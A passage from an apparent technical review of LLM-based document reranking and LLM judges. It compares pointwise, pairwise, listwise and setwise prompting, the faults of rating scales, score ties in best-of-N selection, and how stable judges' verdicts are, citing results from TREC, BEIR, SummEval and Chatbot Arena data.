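A document is relevant to a query if it helps answer the query. Assessors record relevance as yes or no, or as a grade. The TREC scale described in *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025) runs from 0 (not relevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant).

Suppose someone asks whether the Eastgate bus lane made trips faster. Passage A shows that trips became six minutes shorter, and passage C says they take as long as before. Both passages answer the question, so both are highly relevant, but only passage A supports the claim that the lane made trips faster. A perfect relevance ranker could still put passage C first. SciFact, which is also a standard test set for rerankers, has the same limitation because its task is to find evidence for checking a claim, and an abstract that contradicts the claim is useful evidence too. Relevance results can show whether models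 are better at rating or comparing documents, but they are indirect evidence of how well models judge support.

The usual score for a ranking is nDCG@10 (normalised discounted cumulative gain), which rewards relevant documents near the top:

nDCG@10 = (1/*Z*) · Σ *g*ᵢ / log₂(*i* + 1)

Here *g*ᵢ is the human grade of the document in place *i*, the sum covers the first ten places, and *Z* is the sum for the best possible order. If only one document is relevant, the ranking scores 1 when that document is first, 0.63 when it is second and 0.5 when it is third.

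### Four ways to rank with a language model

In yes-or-no scoring, the model sees one document at a time and says whether it is relevant. The program then ranks the documents by the model's probability of saying yes:

score = *p*(yes) / (*p*(yes) + *p*(no))

*Large Language Models are Effective Text Rankers with Pairwise Ranking Prompting* (Qin, Jagerman and colleagues, 2023) argues that scoring each document separately requires too much of the model. A score of 0.75 has to mean the same thing for every document, even though ranking only requires knowing which document is better.

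Pairwise ranking prompting instead shows the model two passages and asks which is more relevant. The program asks about each pair twice, with the order swapped, and counts a win only if both answers agree. In the fullest version, the program compares every passage with every other, gives one point for a win and half a point for a tie, and ranks the passages by their total points. With 100 passages, that takes 9,900 prompts.

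A version that uses fewer prompts starts at the bottom of the BM25 ranking and compares adjacent passages, swapping them if the model picks the lower one. One pass moves the best passage to the top, so ten passes fill the top ten places and take a little under 2,000 prompts.

Listwise ranking shows the model many numbered passages and asks for the whole order, such as "2 > 3 > 1". Sun, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?*, introduced a version known as RankGPT. Since 100 passages were too many for one prompt, RankGPT ranks the bottom 20, then ranks the best ten of those with the ten passages above them, and repeats this until it reaches the top of the list. This takes only nine prompts, but they have to run one after another.

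Zhuang, Zhuang and colleagues (2023) introduced setwise prompting in *A Setwise Approach for Effective and Highly Efficient Zero-shot Ranking*. The model picks the most relevant document from a small set, and a sorting algorithm uses these choices to rank the documents. Heapsort, for example, arranges the documents in a tree in which each document should be more relevant than the ones below it. Checking a document against the two below it takes two pairwise comparisons but only one setwise prompt. Once the tree is in order, the program removes the top document, repairs the tree and repeats until it has ten documents. With sets of three, this takes about 123 prompts for 100 documents. Bubblesort, which moves a small window up the list and carries the winner along, takes about 448. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2025) repeated the setwise experiments and confirmed that the method uses less computation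 than pairwise and listwise ranking while ranking about as well or better.

The table gives nDCG@10 for the other methods on the queries from TREC's 2019 and 2020 deep learning tracks. All the methods reordered the same 100 BM25 results per query.

| Method | Model | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 order, unchanged | – | 0.506 | 0.480 |
| Yes-or-no scoring | FLAN-UL2 | 0.646 | 0.654 |
| Pairwise, every pair | FLAN-UL2 | 0.724 | 0.707 |
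| Pairwise, heapsort | FLAN-UL2 | 0.719 | 0.694 |
| Listwise | GPT-3.5 | 0.658 | 0.629 |
| Listwise | GPT-4 | 0.756 | 0.706 |
| Reranker trained on relevance labels | RankT5 | 0.730 | 0.696 |

The FLAN-UL2 results are close to the fair test described earlier, except that they measure relevance rather than support. The same model ranked the same passages using yes-or-no questions and using comparisons, and comparisons worked better. Ties can't explain the gap, because the yes-or-no scores were based on probabilities. Comparing every pair has the advantage of using each passage in 198 prompts instead of one, which averages out some errors, but heapsort uses far fewer prompts and kept most of the gain. On SciFact, yes-or-no scoring lowered the BM25 ranking's score from 0.679 to 0.647, while comparing every pair raised it to 0.757.

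Listwise ranking was less reliable. FLAN-UL2's listwise answers were mostly unusable, and GPT-3.5's score on the 2019 queries fell from 0.658 to 0.328 when the BM25 order was reversed. A perfect judge would put the same ten passages on top from any starting order, because each window keeps the best ten found so far, so the drop comes from wrong or malformed answers. These errors do less harm when the starting order is already good. Comparing every pair gave a score of 0.724 from either order.

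### Newer rerankers

These models are now old, and longer prompts have made windows of 20 unnecessary. In *More Efficient LLM Reranking with Whole-Pool, Setwise, Long-Context Language Models*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) put all 100 passages in one prompt and have the model name the best and the worst. The program places these two at the ends of the ranking and repeats with the rest, so a complete ranking takes 50 prompts.

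This method used fewer prompts than setwise heapsort but ranked documents less accurately. Across nine open models, its average nDCG@10 was 0.627, compared with 0.667 for heapsort. The gap was smaller for the largest model, Qwen3.5 27B (0.719 against 0.730). Because its prompts were long, the method also used almost four times as many tokens and took 42 seconds per query instead of 24, though heapsort produced only a top ten.

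Comparing passages can also take little compute. *Leveraging Reference Documents for Zero-Shot Ranking via Large Language Models* (2025) has the model compare every passage with the same reference passage, and ranks the passages by how likely the model is to choose them over the reference. The number of prompts therefore grows only in proportion to the number of passages.

Small models trained specifically for ranking now do better than many much larger ones. *DecisionRank* (2026) trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and compared them with other rerankers that had up to 32 billion. Even its smallest model beat all of those rerankers on the TREC queries and on average over BEIR, a collection of search datasets that includes SciFact.

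Researchers have also moved to harder tests, such as BRIGHT. Its 1,384 queries require a model to infer how a document bears on a question, according to *QReason* (2026). The 8B DecisionRank model scored 0.369 on BRIGHT, 0.010 above the best listwise competitor, but scored below that competitor on a medical test (0.436 against 0.445). Even on BRIGHT, models don't seem to need to write out their reasoning. In *Query-focused and Memory-aware Reranker for Long Context Processing* (2026), a 3B model that doesn't do so beat a 32B reasoning reranker trained on the same data.

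Such small differences depend partly on the relevance labels. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) relabelled BRIGHT with an LLM judge and used a statistical model to put the judgments for different queries on one scale. Jina Reranker v3 scored well above Qwen3-Reranker-0.6B with the original labels (0.240 against 0.187) but slightly below it with the new ones (0.544 against 0.547).

### Faults of Likert scales

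The 2023 results led many researchers to think that language models are better at comparing documents than at rating them. Several faults in Likert scales could produce this impression.

Averaging grades treats the steps between them as equal, but they can differ greatly. In the TREC 2024 support labels described earlier, unaided assessors found full support in 8% of the passages that GPT-4o had labelled "no support", 25% of those it had labelled "partial" and 66% of those it had labelled "full". The chance of full support therefore rose by 17 percentage points from "no support" to "partial" and by 41 points from "partial" to "full". The chance of at least some support rose more over the first step (34 points) than over the second (29 points).

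**The anchors, the descriptions attached to each grade, are vague.** On the 11-point scale in *Likert or Not* (Godfrey, Nie and colleagues, 2025), a 2 is "barely relevant to the query" and a 3 is "only marginally related to the query". That distinction seems hard to apply consistently. GPT-4o ranked documents no better with these 11 levels than with seven.

Vague criteria cause similar trouble for people. In SummEval, a set of 1,700 machine-written summaries, experts rated each summary from 1 to 5 on several qualities. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.80 on whether the summary was factually consistent with its source but only 0.40 on whether it covered the main points.

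**Clustered ratings produce ties.** *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges on responses to 5,000 prompts and found that their ratings clustered near the top of the scale. In the spacecraft experiment described earlier, Flash gave equal scores to half of the pairs it rated within a stage of training, and GPT-5 also gives some pairs of answers equal scores.

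**Grades change between runs.** *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) gave three open models the same prompts three times and measured how closely each model's grades matched across runs.

| Judge | Is the summary consistent with its source? | Which conversation is better? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

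The figures are Krippendorff's alphas, and researchers usually want at least 0.8. Answers to the summary question were unstable even though it had only two options, so instability isn't limited to long scales. Comparisons can be unstable too. The conversation question was pairwise, with ties allowed, and Qwen3 gave the same answer all three times in only 61% of cases. The tasks differ too much to show which kind of question is less stable.

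Taking the majority answer from three runs raised accuracy on the summaries by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points. Haldar and Hockenmaier also conclude that turning off random sampling, so that a model repeats its answer, hurts accuracy. The evidence for this is weak, because the losses were 0.2 to 0.7 points, no larger than the normal variation between runs.

**Grades change with the prompt.** In *非関連度スコアを用いた pointwiseリランキング手法の検証*, a Japanese study from the telecoms company NTT, Katsuno, Okugawa and colleagues found that asking language models how irrelevant a document is does not simply reverse their relevance grades. The models sometimes rated relevance too generously, and ranking by irrelevance scores instead gave significantly better results on several datasets, especially with GPT models. Changing the prompt also moved the threshold of the citation checker AttrScore by more than half a unit.

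### When grades can't recover the true ranking

Unequal steps cause a problem that no amount of data can fix. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, studied how to use a judge's grades to rank several models by the average true quality of their answers. The true grades are unknown, but the judge can grade as many answers as needed.

They assume that the judge treats every model alike, so an answer of a given true quality has the same chance of getting each grade no matter which model wrote it. They also assume that better answers are less likely to get the lowest grade.

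With two grades, these assumptions are enough to recover the ranking. Suppose the judge says yes to a share *H* of good answers and a share *F* of bad ones. If a share π of a model's answers are good, the judge says yes to

*q* = *F* + (*H* − *F*)π

of them. As long as *H* is larger than *F*, a model with a higher *q* must also have a higher π. The judge can be weak, and nobody needs to know *H* or *F*, though without them nobody can calculate π itself. If the judge favours its own answers but treats the other models alike, two such judges and at least four models are enough.

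With three or more grades, the same assumptions no longer guarantee the right ranking. In this example, a judge has graded 100 answers from each of two models:

| | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 30 | 50 | 20 | 1.90 |
| Model Y | 35 | 35 | 30 | 1.95 |

If the judge makes no mistakes, model Y is better. But suppose the judge is strict and marks down half of the answers that deserve a 2 and half of those that deserve a 3, each by one grade. Model X's deserved grades are then 60 twos and 40 threes, averaging 2.40, while model Y's are 30 ones, 10 twos and 60 threes, averaging 2.30, so model X is better. The observed grades are identical in both cases, and more answers in the same proportions wouldn't show which kind of judge produced them.

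In terms of the observed shares γ₁, γ₂ and γ₃, a model's true average is

*w*₁γ₁ + *w*₂γ₂ + *w*₃γ₃

where the weights depend on the judge's habits. They are 1, 2 and 3 for the perfect judge and 1, 3 and 3 for the strict one. A two-level scale has only one step, so its size can't affect the ranking. A three-level scale has two steps, and the ranking can depend on which is larger.

Some rankings are still reliable, because two models can differ so much that any plausible weights give the same order. For the rest, Vossler and colleagues use Bayesian statistics to state their assumptions about the judge and test how much the ranking depends on them. In some cases, this raised the share of uncertainty intervals that contained the true value by 30%.

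### Longer scales in "Likert or Not"

The theorem concerns averages over many answers, so it doesn't mean that two levels are best for ranking documents. A reranker usually gives each document only one grade, and with two levels most of the 100 documents will be tied.

Zhuang, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Yes and No*, found that LLMs rank documents better with three or four relevance labels than with two. Godfrey and colleagues then tested longer scales directly against listwise ranking. They first had GPT-4o grade each document separately on scales with 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 levels, with a written description of each level. The documents were the top 100 BM25 results for queries from ten public datasets, the two TREC sets and eight from BEIR. The table shows the published scores averaged across the ten datasets.

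| Method | Average nDCG@10 |
|---|---|
| 2 levels | 0.527 |
| 3 levels | 0.558 |
| 5 levels | 0.568 |
| 7 levels | 0.574 |
| 11 levels | 0.571 |
| Listwise ranking | 0.585 |

Grading each document on seven levels instead of two closed about four-fifths of the gap between separate grading and listwise ranking. Studies that compared listwise ranking with two-level grades had therefore greatly understated how well separate grading can work.

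They then compared the 11-point scale with two kinds of listwise ranking, using GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B. The first was RankGPT's sliding window, and the second was a form of quicksort that ranks each batch of ten documents together with the same ten reference documents. Both methods ranked all 100 documents, then reranked the top 50, then the top 20.

The researchers tested significance by repeatedly resampling each dataset's queries with replacement and calculating the average difference in nDCG@10 each time. They counted a listwise gain as significant if the 95% confidence interval was above zero. This happened in only nine of the 40 combinations of model and dataset, all of them on DBPedia, News or SciFact.

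The other 31 results don't show that the methods are equally good. The 2019 TREC set, for example, has only 43 queries, so a modest difference could easily go undetected. On average, though, Claude showed no listwise advantage, scoring 0.582 with separate grades and 0.572 with the sliding window.

Listwise ranking did best on some of the most relevant data. On SciFact, the closest of the ten datasets to citation checking, the sliding window beat separate grades for all four models, by 0.021 to 0.095. Listwise ranking also did well on two private datasets, which had 334 queries about US tax law and expert relevance labels. Three models each ranked whole documents and shorter passages with both listwise methods, and 11 of the 12 results were significantly better than separate grading. GPT-4o and Claude gained at most about 0.03, while Llama gained 0.05 to 0.06.

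The private results may be more trustworthy because, as Godfrey and colleagues point out, a model that had memorised a public test would do well with either method, which would hide a real difference between the two. Comparing may also simply help more on text like the tax documents.

Another experiment had the models rank a list and grade every document in it at the same time, then measured how well the grades separated relevant from irrelevant documents across a whole dataset. On SciFact, seeing the list helped a great deal, raising GPT-4o's area under the ROC curve from 0.924 to at least 0.980. On a set of questions about Covid, it lowered the area for every model. Over all 40 combinations, at least one listwise method gave significantly better grades in ten, while both gave significantly worse grades in 15 or 17, depending on the measure. One possible reason is that a model grades a document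 partly by comparing it with the others in its list, so a mediocre document gets a high grade in a poor list. That wouldn't harm the ranking within a list, but it would make grades from different lists harder to compare.

The listwise methods also used about 3.4 times as many tokens as separate grading, and the sliding window method had to process its batches one after another.

### Averaging the possible grades

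A finer scale reduces ties, but the judge still reports only one grade. A second repair is the probability-weighted average described earlier. If *p*(*r*) is the probability that the model assigns to grade *r*, the score is the mean:

score = Σ *r* · *p*(*r*)

Suppose a judge rates two documents from 1 to 5:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Most likely grade | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 4 | 4.40 |
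| Document 2 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0 | 4 | 3.35 |

Both documents get a 4 if the program takes the most likely grade (the mode). The mean ranks document 1 higher, because the judge assigned it a 5 with almost the same probability as a 4, while document 2 had substantial probability on lower grades.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that the mean consistently did better than the mode in separate, pairwise and listwise judging. *Beyond Yes and No* found that ranking by the generated labels worked worse than ranking by the probabilities, because it produced ties. Godfrey and colleagues used the mode because they couldn't get probabilities from every model they tested. Using the mean might have narrowed their gap further.

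Averaging doesn't solve every problem with rating scales. Yes-or-no scoring is already the mean of a two-level scale, with no as 0 and yes as 1, yet FLAN-UL2 ranked documents much better by comparing them. The mean also treats the steps between grades as equal, so it can put two documents in the wrong order if the steps are unequal.

Averaging the possible grades, weighted by their probabilities, may help less when the judge reasons in writing before it grades. The reasoning often leads to one grade, which then gets almost all the probability. Wang and colleagues found that reasoning often narrowed the distribution in this way and made the judgments worse. Running the judge several times and averaging the grades can recover some of the spread without access to the probabilities, but each extra run takes as much computation as the first.

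## Tied scores and forced preferences in 7,000 answer pairs

When a judge gives two answers the same score, anyone choosing between them by score has to pick at random. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured how much such ties worsen the choice of answer and how much of that loss direct comparison recovers. The study concerns the quality of chatbot answers rather than whether documents support claims, but it applies both absolute and comparative questions to the same decision.

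The data are 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models, each with five answers. Two answers come from Llama 3.3 70B with the same instructions, one from that model with different instructions, and one from a larger Llama model. The fifth is deliberately bad, and the main test excludes it. The judge scored each answer separately on a scale from 0 to 100.

Each answer also has a reference score from 0 to 1, which stands in for its true quality. GPT-5, not human voters, assigned these scores, as Landesberg and Narayan (2025) explain in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, an earlier paper on the same prompts and kinds of answer.

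### What a tie costs

The main measure is recovery, the share of the possible gain over random choice that the judge achieves:

recovery = (*J* − *R*) / (*B* − *R*)

Here *J* is the average reference score of the answers the judge picks, *R* is the average for random picks, and *B* is the average for the best answer to each prompt.

In Landesberg's example, four answers to one prompt have reference scores of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random pick averages about 0.74. A judge that ties all four does no better, so its recovery is 0%. A judge that ties only the top two would average 0.80, for a recovery of 37%. A judge that always picks the second-best answer would have a recovery of −27%, because that answer scores below the average.

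On the 5,000 prompts, the judge recovered 21.0% of the possible gain. It used only about 20 different scores, and two answers to the same prompt tied 66.5% of the time. In a sample of 500 prompts, at least two answers shared the top score for 99% of them.

Twenty values would be enough if the judge spread its scores across them. In Landesberg's simulation, a 20-step scale recovered 54.9% of the gain, compared with 57.6% for a continuous one. But real scores cluster, and *From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) found that 61% of the judge scores in a public sample from the earlier project were exactly 85. At that rate, two unrelated answers would both score 85 about 37% of the time.

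Rescaling the scores afterwards can't help, because equal scores stay equal. Other methods can break ties, but they help only as far as they distinguish better answers from worse ones. Adjusting the scores for answer length broke ties, and recovery rose by 2.6 points on average across five judges, but the adjusted scores agreed with the reference less often about which of two answers was better. Landesberg also averaged five scores per answer, which cut ties for first place from 99% to 29% and raised the share of cases where the judge picked the best answer from 48.4% to 51.4%.

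### Agreement across prompts and within a prompt

A common check on a judge is the correlation between its scores and the reference scores over all the answers. This judge's correlation was 0.47, which looks respectable, although the judge recovered very little.

The four-answer example shows how this can happen. Suppose a second, harder prompt has answers with reference scores of 0.40, 0.20, 0.19 and 0.18. If a judge gives every answer to the first prompt a 75 and every answer to the second a 25, its scores have a correlation of 0.94 with the reference scores because they reflect which prompt got better answers. But its recovery is 0% because the tied scores don't help pick the best answer to either prompt.

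Landesberg separates the two kinds of agreement by subtracting each prompt's average from its scores. The correlation between the remainders was only 0.27. The overall correlation combines both kinds:

*r* = *r*(between prompts) · √(0.74 · 0.81) + *r*(within prompts) · √(0.26 · 0.19)

The numbers under the roots are the shares of variance between and within prompts, first for the judge and then for the reference. The second term is 0.06. The other 0.41 comes from agreement about prompts, which doesn't help in choosing an answer.

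If scores and qualities were normally distributed and scores never tied, recovery would equal the within-prompt correlation of 0.27. An answer scoring *s* standard deviations above average would be expected to have quality 0.27 · *s* standard deviations above average. The highest of four scores is, on average, as many standard deviations above the mean as the highest of four qualities, so the judge would get 27% of the possible gain. Actual recovery was 21%, and Landesberg attributes the shortfall to ties and other departures from this model.

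Adding the deliberately bad answers raises the same judge's correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%. On pairs of ordinary answers, the judge is still right only 67.6% of the time when its scores differ. The two recovery figures imply that a judge could reach about 58% recovery by avoiding the bad answer and picking at random from the other four. A citation test full of unrelated documents would inflate a judge's results in the same way.

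### Comparing the same pairs directly

Landesberg then had GPT-5 compare 7,000 pairs of answers, where both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt. The judge could answer A, B or tie, but its instructions allowed a tie only if the answers were truly indistinguishable.

| | Separate scores | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Agreement with the reference when not tied | 75.2% | 81.1% |
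| Agreement when a tie counts as half | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Recovery | 21.1% | 61.2% |

The pairs include 500 with a deliberately bad answer, which raise the results in both columns.

In 3,662 pairs, the scores tied but the reference ranked one answer higher. Direct comparison produced a winner in 97.9% of these pairs and was right 78.5% of the time. Its accuracy was 66.3% when the reference scores were close and 94.1% when they were far apart. Random guessing would have been right half the time, so these pairs account for most of the rise from 60.5% to 80.6%.

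However, the judge may have changed along with the question. The paper names the same version of GPT-5 as the judge for both questions, at temperature 0. In the earlier paper, Landesberg and Narayan used GPT-5 only for the reference scores, at temperature 1 because 0 wasn't available. They used the much cheaper GPT-4.1-nano for the judge's scores.

The tie rates also suggest a mix-up over which model produced the separate scores. GPT-5's reference scores tied in only 16.1% of pairs, so it would be odd for a second set of GPT-5 scores on the same scale to tie in 66.5%. If the separate scores came from GPT-4.1-nano, much of the jump from 21% to 61% would come from using a stronger judge. The reference also favours the comparisons, because the 78.5% partly measures how well GPT-5 agrees with itself.

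### Four answers instead of two

The paper's appendix describes a smaller test of how many tokens each method used. With four answers per prompt, scoring each answer separately takes four calls, while comparing every pair takes six.

| Judge | Method | Recovery | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, 100 prompts | Separate scores | 26.2% | 199,087 |
| | All six comparisons | 12.3% | 478,549 |
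| | Four of the comparisons | 14.5% | – |
| GPT-5, 40 prompts | Separate scores | 79.8% | 180,389 |
| | All six comparisons | 68.6% | 370,950 |
| | Four of the comparisons | 73.2% | – |

Separate scoring did better with both judges and used less than half as many tokens as the full round of comparisons. The paper treats four comparisons as equal to separate scoring in token use. But if every comparison uses the same number of tokens, four would use about 60% more than separate scoring with GPT-4.1-mini and 37% more with GPT-5.

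The samples are small and the results have no confidence intervals. In another of the paper's tests, on 500 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini's separate scores recovered 43.6%, so the 26.2% here may not be typical. Oddly, four comparisons did better than six, which suggests that differences of a few points are noise.

In another test, with 3,741 prompts and four answers per prompt, comparisons recovered 51.3% and separate scores recovered 20.7%. That test seems to use the same scores and comparisons as the 7,000 pairs, so the doubt about the models applies there too. Almost none of its prompts had comparisons for all six pairs of answers.

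The signal detection model predicts that comparing helps only when separate scores lose information. GPT-5's scores recovered 79.8% in the small test, so they probably left few ties to break. GPT-4.1-mini's result is harder to explain, because it tied 57.8% of pairs in the 500-prompt test. Its comparisons were presumably poor enough to cancel the benefit of breaking ties. The small Llama-3.1-8B also did better by scoring than by comparing on RewardBench.

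### When the sign of a score gap is worth more than its size

Separate scores can also produce a preference, because the sign of the gap between them shows which answer is better. Sood argues that the sign is often more useful than the size. If a judge starts giving only scores in the 80s, a gap of 20 points may shrink to five, but the better answer still scores higher. The sign alone doesn't show whether an answer won narrowly or by a lot. The size can show this, but only if a given gap means roughly the same thing from one prompt to the next.

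Sood tested this on 480 answers scored by GPT-4.1-nano, using GPT-5's scores as the reference. The two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.39, but when GPT-4.1-nano gave two answers different scores, the higher-scored one also had the higher GPT-5 score 73.6% of the time. When GPT-4.1-nano's scores tied, GPT-5's scores favored each answer about half the time. Larger gaps were more reliable. Sood's fitted curve gives an answer with a 10-point lead a 60% chance of being better, and one with a 30-point lead a 78% chance.

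Those figures mostly compare answers to different prompts, so they are weak evidence of how well the judge chooses between answers to the same prompt. Sood had 49 pairs that shared a prompt. The judge gave the two answers different scores in 26 of them and ranked 22 of those correctly. But 18 of the 26 included a deliberately bad answer. The judge ranked all 18 correctly, but only four of the other eight.

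A tie was still a hint that the two answers were about equally good. The scores tied in 12 of 14 pairs when both answers came from the same model with the same instructions, in 9 of 15 when the instructions differed, and in 2 of 20 when one answer was deliberately bad. A comparative prompt that discourages ties loses this information.

### Preferences that change when the judge is asked again

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini had to choose between two answers to each of 29 tasks. Each model compared every pair 50 times and scored each answer separately 50 times. The answers were close by design, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10.

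The flip rate is the share of runs that disagree with the most common verdict. It averaged 13.6% and was above 20% on 28% of tasks. On one coding task, GPT-4o-mini made its most common choice in only 27 of 50 runs.

The paper concludes that forced choices amplify quality differences that don't exist. Its data support this for some tasks but not most. In 45 of the 58 combinations of judge and task, one answer won at least 33 of the 50 runs, which would happen less than 5% of the time with a fair coin. In 18 combinations, the judge gave the same verdict in all 50 runs.

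The small score gaps don't show that the answers were equal either. Repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.60, so with 50 scores per answer, noise alone would produce an average gap of about 0.10. The observed average gaps were larger, at 0.19 and 0.36. The paper's significance test compared the overall scores of the two sets of answers, so real gaps in opposite directions could cancel out.

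The stable verdicts might still reflect something other than quality. The paper randomised the order of the answers, but it uses "A" both for the answer shown first and for the one GPT-4o-mini wrote. Readers therefore can't tell a habit of choosing the first answer from a preference for one model's writing.

### Using repeated runs to test a preference

If a judge has more evidence for one answer, that answer should win most of the runs, even when the scores are equal; otherwise the wins should split about evenly. A few runs are seldom enough to tell. A judge with no preference will pick the same answer in all of five runs about 6% of the time, but in at least nine of ten runs only about 2% of the time.

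In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, a single run matched the majority of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time. A majority vote needed three runs to reach 90% and 11 to reach 95%. On the 15 least stable tasks, it needed 15 runs to reach 90%.

At temperature 0, flip rates fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. This makes results easier to reproduce, but it can also hide a weak preference, because a judge that only slightly prefers one answer may choose it every time. Sampling repeatedly at a higher temperature shows how strong the preference is.

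Some verdicts change even at temperature 0. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran Gemini 2.5 Pro ten times on 5,000 comparisons. On average, two runs disagreed on 4.9% of the comparisons. The verdict changed at least once in 12.5% of the comparisons, and within that group two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. For Claude Haiku 4.5, two runs disagreed on only 0.13% of all comparisons on average.

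Separate scores were unstable too. On another benchmark, which of two separately scored answers scored higher changed from run to run in 0.7% to 14.7% of cases, depending on the judge. The errors largely averaged out over a whole benchmark, and no model went from beating the baseline to losing to it.

Repeated runs should also swap the order of the answers. If a judge picks a given answer with probability *p* in either order, two independent runs will disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than 50%. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found that four older open models reversed their verdicts on 55.4% of pairs when the order changed. Random noise alone can't explain that, so order must have influenced the verdicts. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) checks each pair in both orders, as pairwise ranking prompting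 does, and also lets the judge report no preference.

A reversal is more worrying when people rated the two items far apart. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, had six models compare texts that people had already rated, showing each pair in both orders. On one set of school texts, GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict in both orders for 66% of the closest pairs and 96% of the most distant pairs. Across the models and two sets of texts, a judge's consistency on distant pairs correlated at 0.90 with how closely its overall ranking matched the human one. For close pairs, the correlation was 0.25 and not statistically significant. Reversals on close pairs are therefore weak evidence against a judge, though they matter to someone who must choose between those two items.

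Asking the judge to estimate a probability can help when repeated runs are too expensive. In a test on 490 pairs, Landesberg asked it how likely answer A was to be better. Estimates above 80% averaged 88%, and A was better in 76% of those pairs. The probabilities the model assigned to the letters A and B were far more overconfident. When the probability for A was above 80%, it averaged 98%, but A was better only 61% of the time.

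Repeating a comparison can't show that a stable preference is groundless. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 chose the answer with citations 85.8% of the time in pairs whose content was otherwise the same. Two judges can also consistently prefer opposite answers. On one of the hard tasks in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, GPT-4o-mini chose answer A in all 50 runs and GPT-4.1-mini chose answer B in 45. More runs wouldn't show which judge was right. That would take a human label or another independent check.

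## Comparing whole texts: summaries, essays and legal drafts

Checks of this kind exist for whole texts because people have already graded large sets of summaries and essays. Summaries are the closest to citation checking, since raters often score them for "consistency", meaning that the source document supports what the summary says. A summary can read well without being consistent, so results for consistency matter more here than results for fluency or coherence (how well the sentences fit together).

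### Consistency in summaries

Two studies had models rate and compare the SummEval summaries described earlier, using 16 summaries for each of 100 source texts. *LLM Comparative Assessment* (Liusie, Manakul and Gales, 2023) gave the judge a source text and two summaries and asked which summary was more consistent. It compared every pair in both orders, using 240 prompts per source text, and ranked the summaries by their share of wins.

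Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Human Judgement*, needed far fewer comparisons with PairS, a method based on merge sort, which builds a long sorted list by repeatedly merging shorter ones. At each step, the judge compares the items at the front of two sorted lists, and the program moves the winner to the merged list. Sorting 16 summaries this way takes at most 49 comparisons. Sorting 1,056 stories took 9,762 comparisons with one model, while comparing every pair once would take 557,040.

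Merge sort relies on the judge preferring A to C whenever it prefers A to B and B to C, but LLM judges sometimes don't. A fuller version of PairS therefore keeps both possible orders when the judge is unsure and continues with each. At the end, it picks the order whose neighbouring items have the highest combined probability.

Both studies also tested G-Eval, which rates each summary separately using detailed instructions and the probability-weighted average described earlier. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation with the human scores, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. In each cell, the first figure is for G-Eval and the second for comparison.

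| Study | Judge | Consistency | Fluency | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liusie and colleagues | FlanT5-3B | 0.29, 0.47 | 0.10, 0.33 | 0.11, 0.51 |
| | FlanT5-11B | 0.29, 0.37 | 0.21, 0.30 | 0.19, 0.44 |
| | Llama-2 7B | 0.29, 0.25 | 0.23, 0.20 | 0.28, 0.28 |
| | Llama-2 13B | 0.34, 0.40 | 0.17, 0.31 | 0.53, 0.41 |
| Liu and colleagues | Mistral 7B | 0.39, 0.30 | 0.20, 0.24 | 0.25, 0.28 |
| | Llama-2 7B | 0.23, 0.31 | 0.07, 0.18 | 0.15, 0.17 |
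| | GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.47, 0.45 | 0.29, 0.37 | 0.30, 0.42 |
| | GPT-4-turbo | 0.45, 0.47 | 0.42, 0.48 | 0.45, 0.53 |

Comparison helped least with consistency, where it raised the correlation by 0.03 on average, compared with 0.09 for fluency and 0.10 for coherence. Both studies tested Llama-2 7B, and comparing made it worse at judging consistency in one study and better in the other, so the prompts and the ranking method evidently mattered a lot.

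Comparison looks much better when the alternative is a plain rating from a weak model. When Liusie and colleagues asked for a score from 1 to 10, the ratings from the four models in the upper half of the table had correlations of only 0.07 to 0.20 for consistency. But plain ratings from the strongest judges, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo, already had correlations of 0.49 and 0.46. With comparison these were 0.45 and 0.47, so the advantage was roughly zero. Comparison therefore doesn't have a clear advantage for consistency across models, and all these models are very old by 2026 standards.

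Liu and colleagues attribute the poor result for consistency to the human scores, because 86.7% of the summaries had the top score. Suppose 14 of a text's 16 summaries have a 5 and the other two have a 4. In 91 of the 120 possible pairs, both summaries have a 5, so neither is the right choice. A judge that ranked all 16 without ties would have a correlation with the human scores of at most 0.57, even if it put the two worse summaries last, whereas a judge that gave the 14 a 5 and the other two a 4 would have a correlation of 1. This measure therefore favours ratings when most of the texts are equally good, as the citations from a good system may also be.

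When the human scores did differ, comparison was more accurate for consistency than for any other quality. FlanT5-3B picked the better summary in 82% of these pairs for consistency, 69% for coherence and 68% for fluency, and the other three models in the study showed the same pattern. There are no matching figures for ratings, so these results don't show that comparison was more accurate than rating on these pairs.

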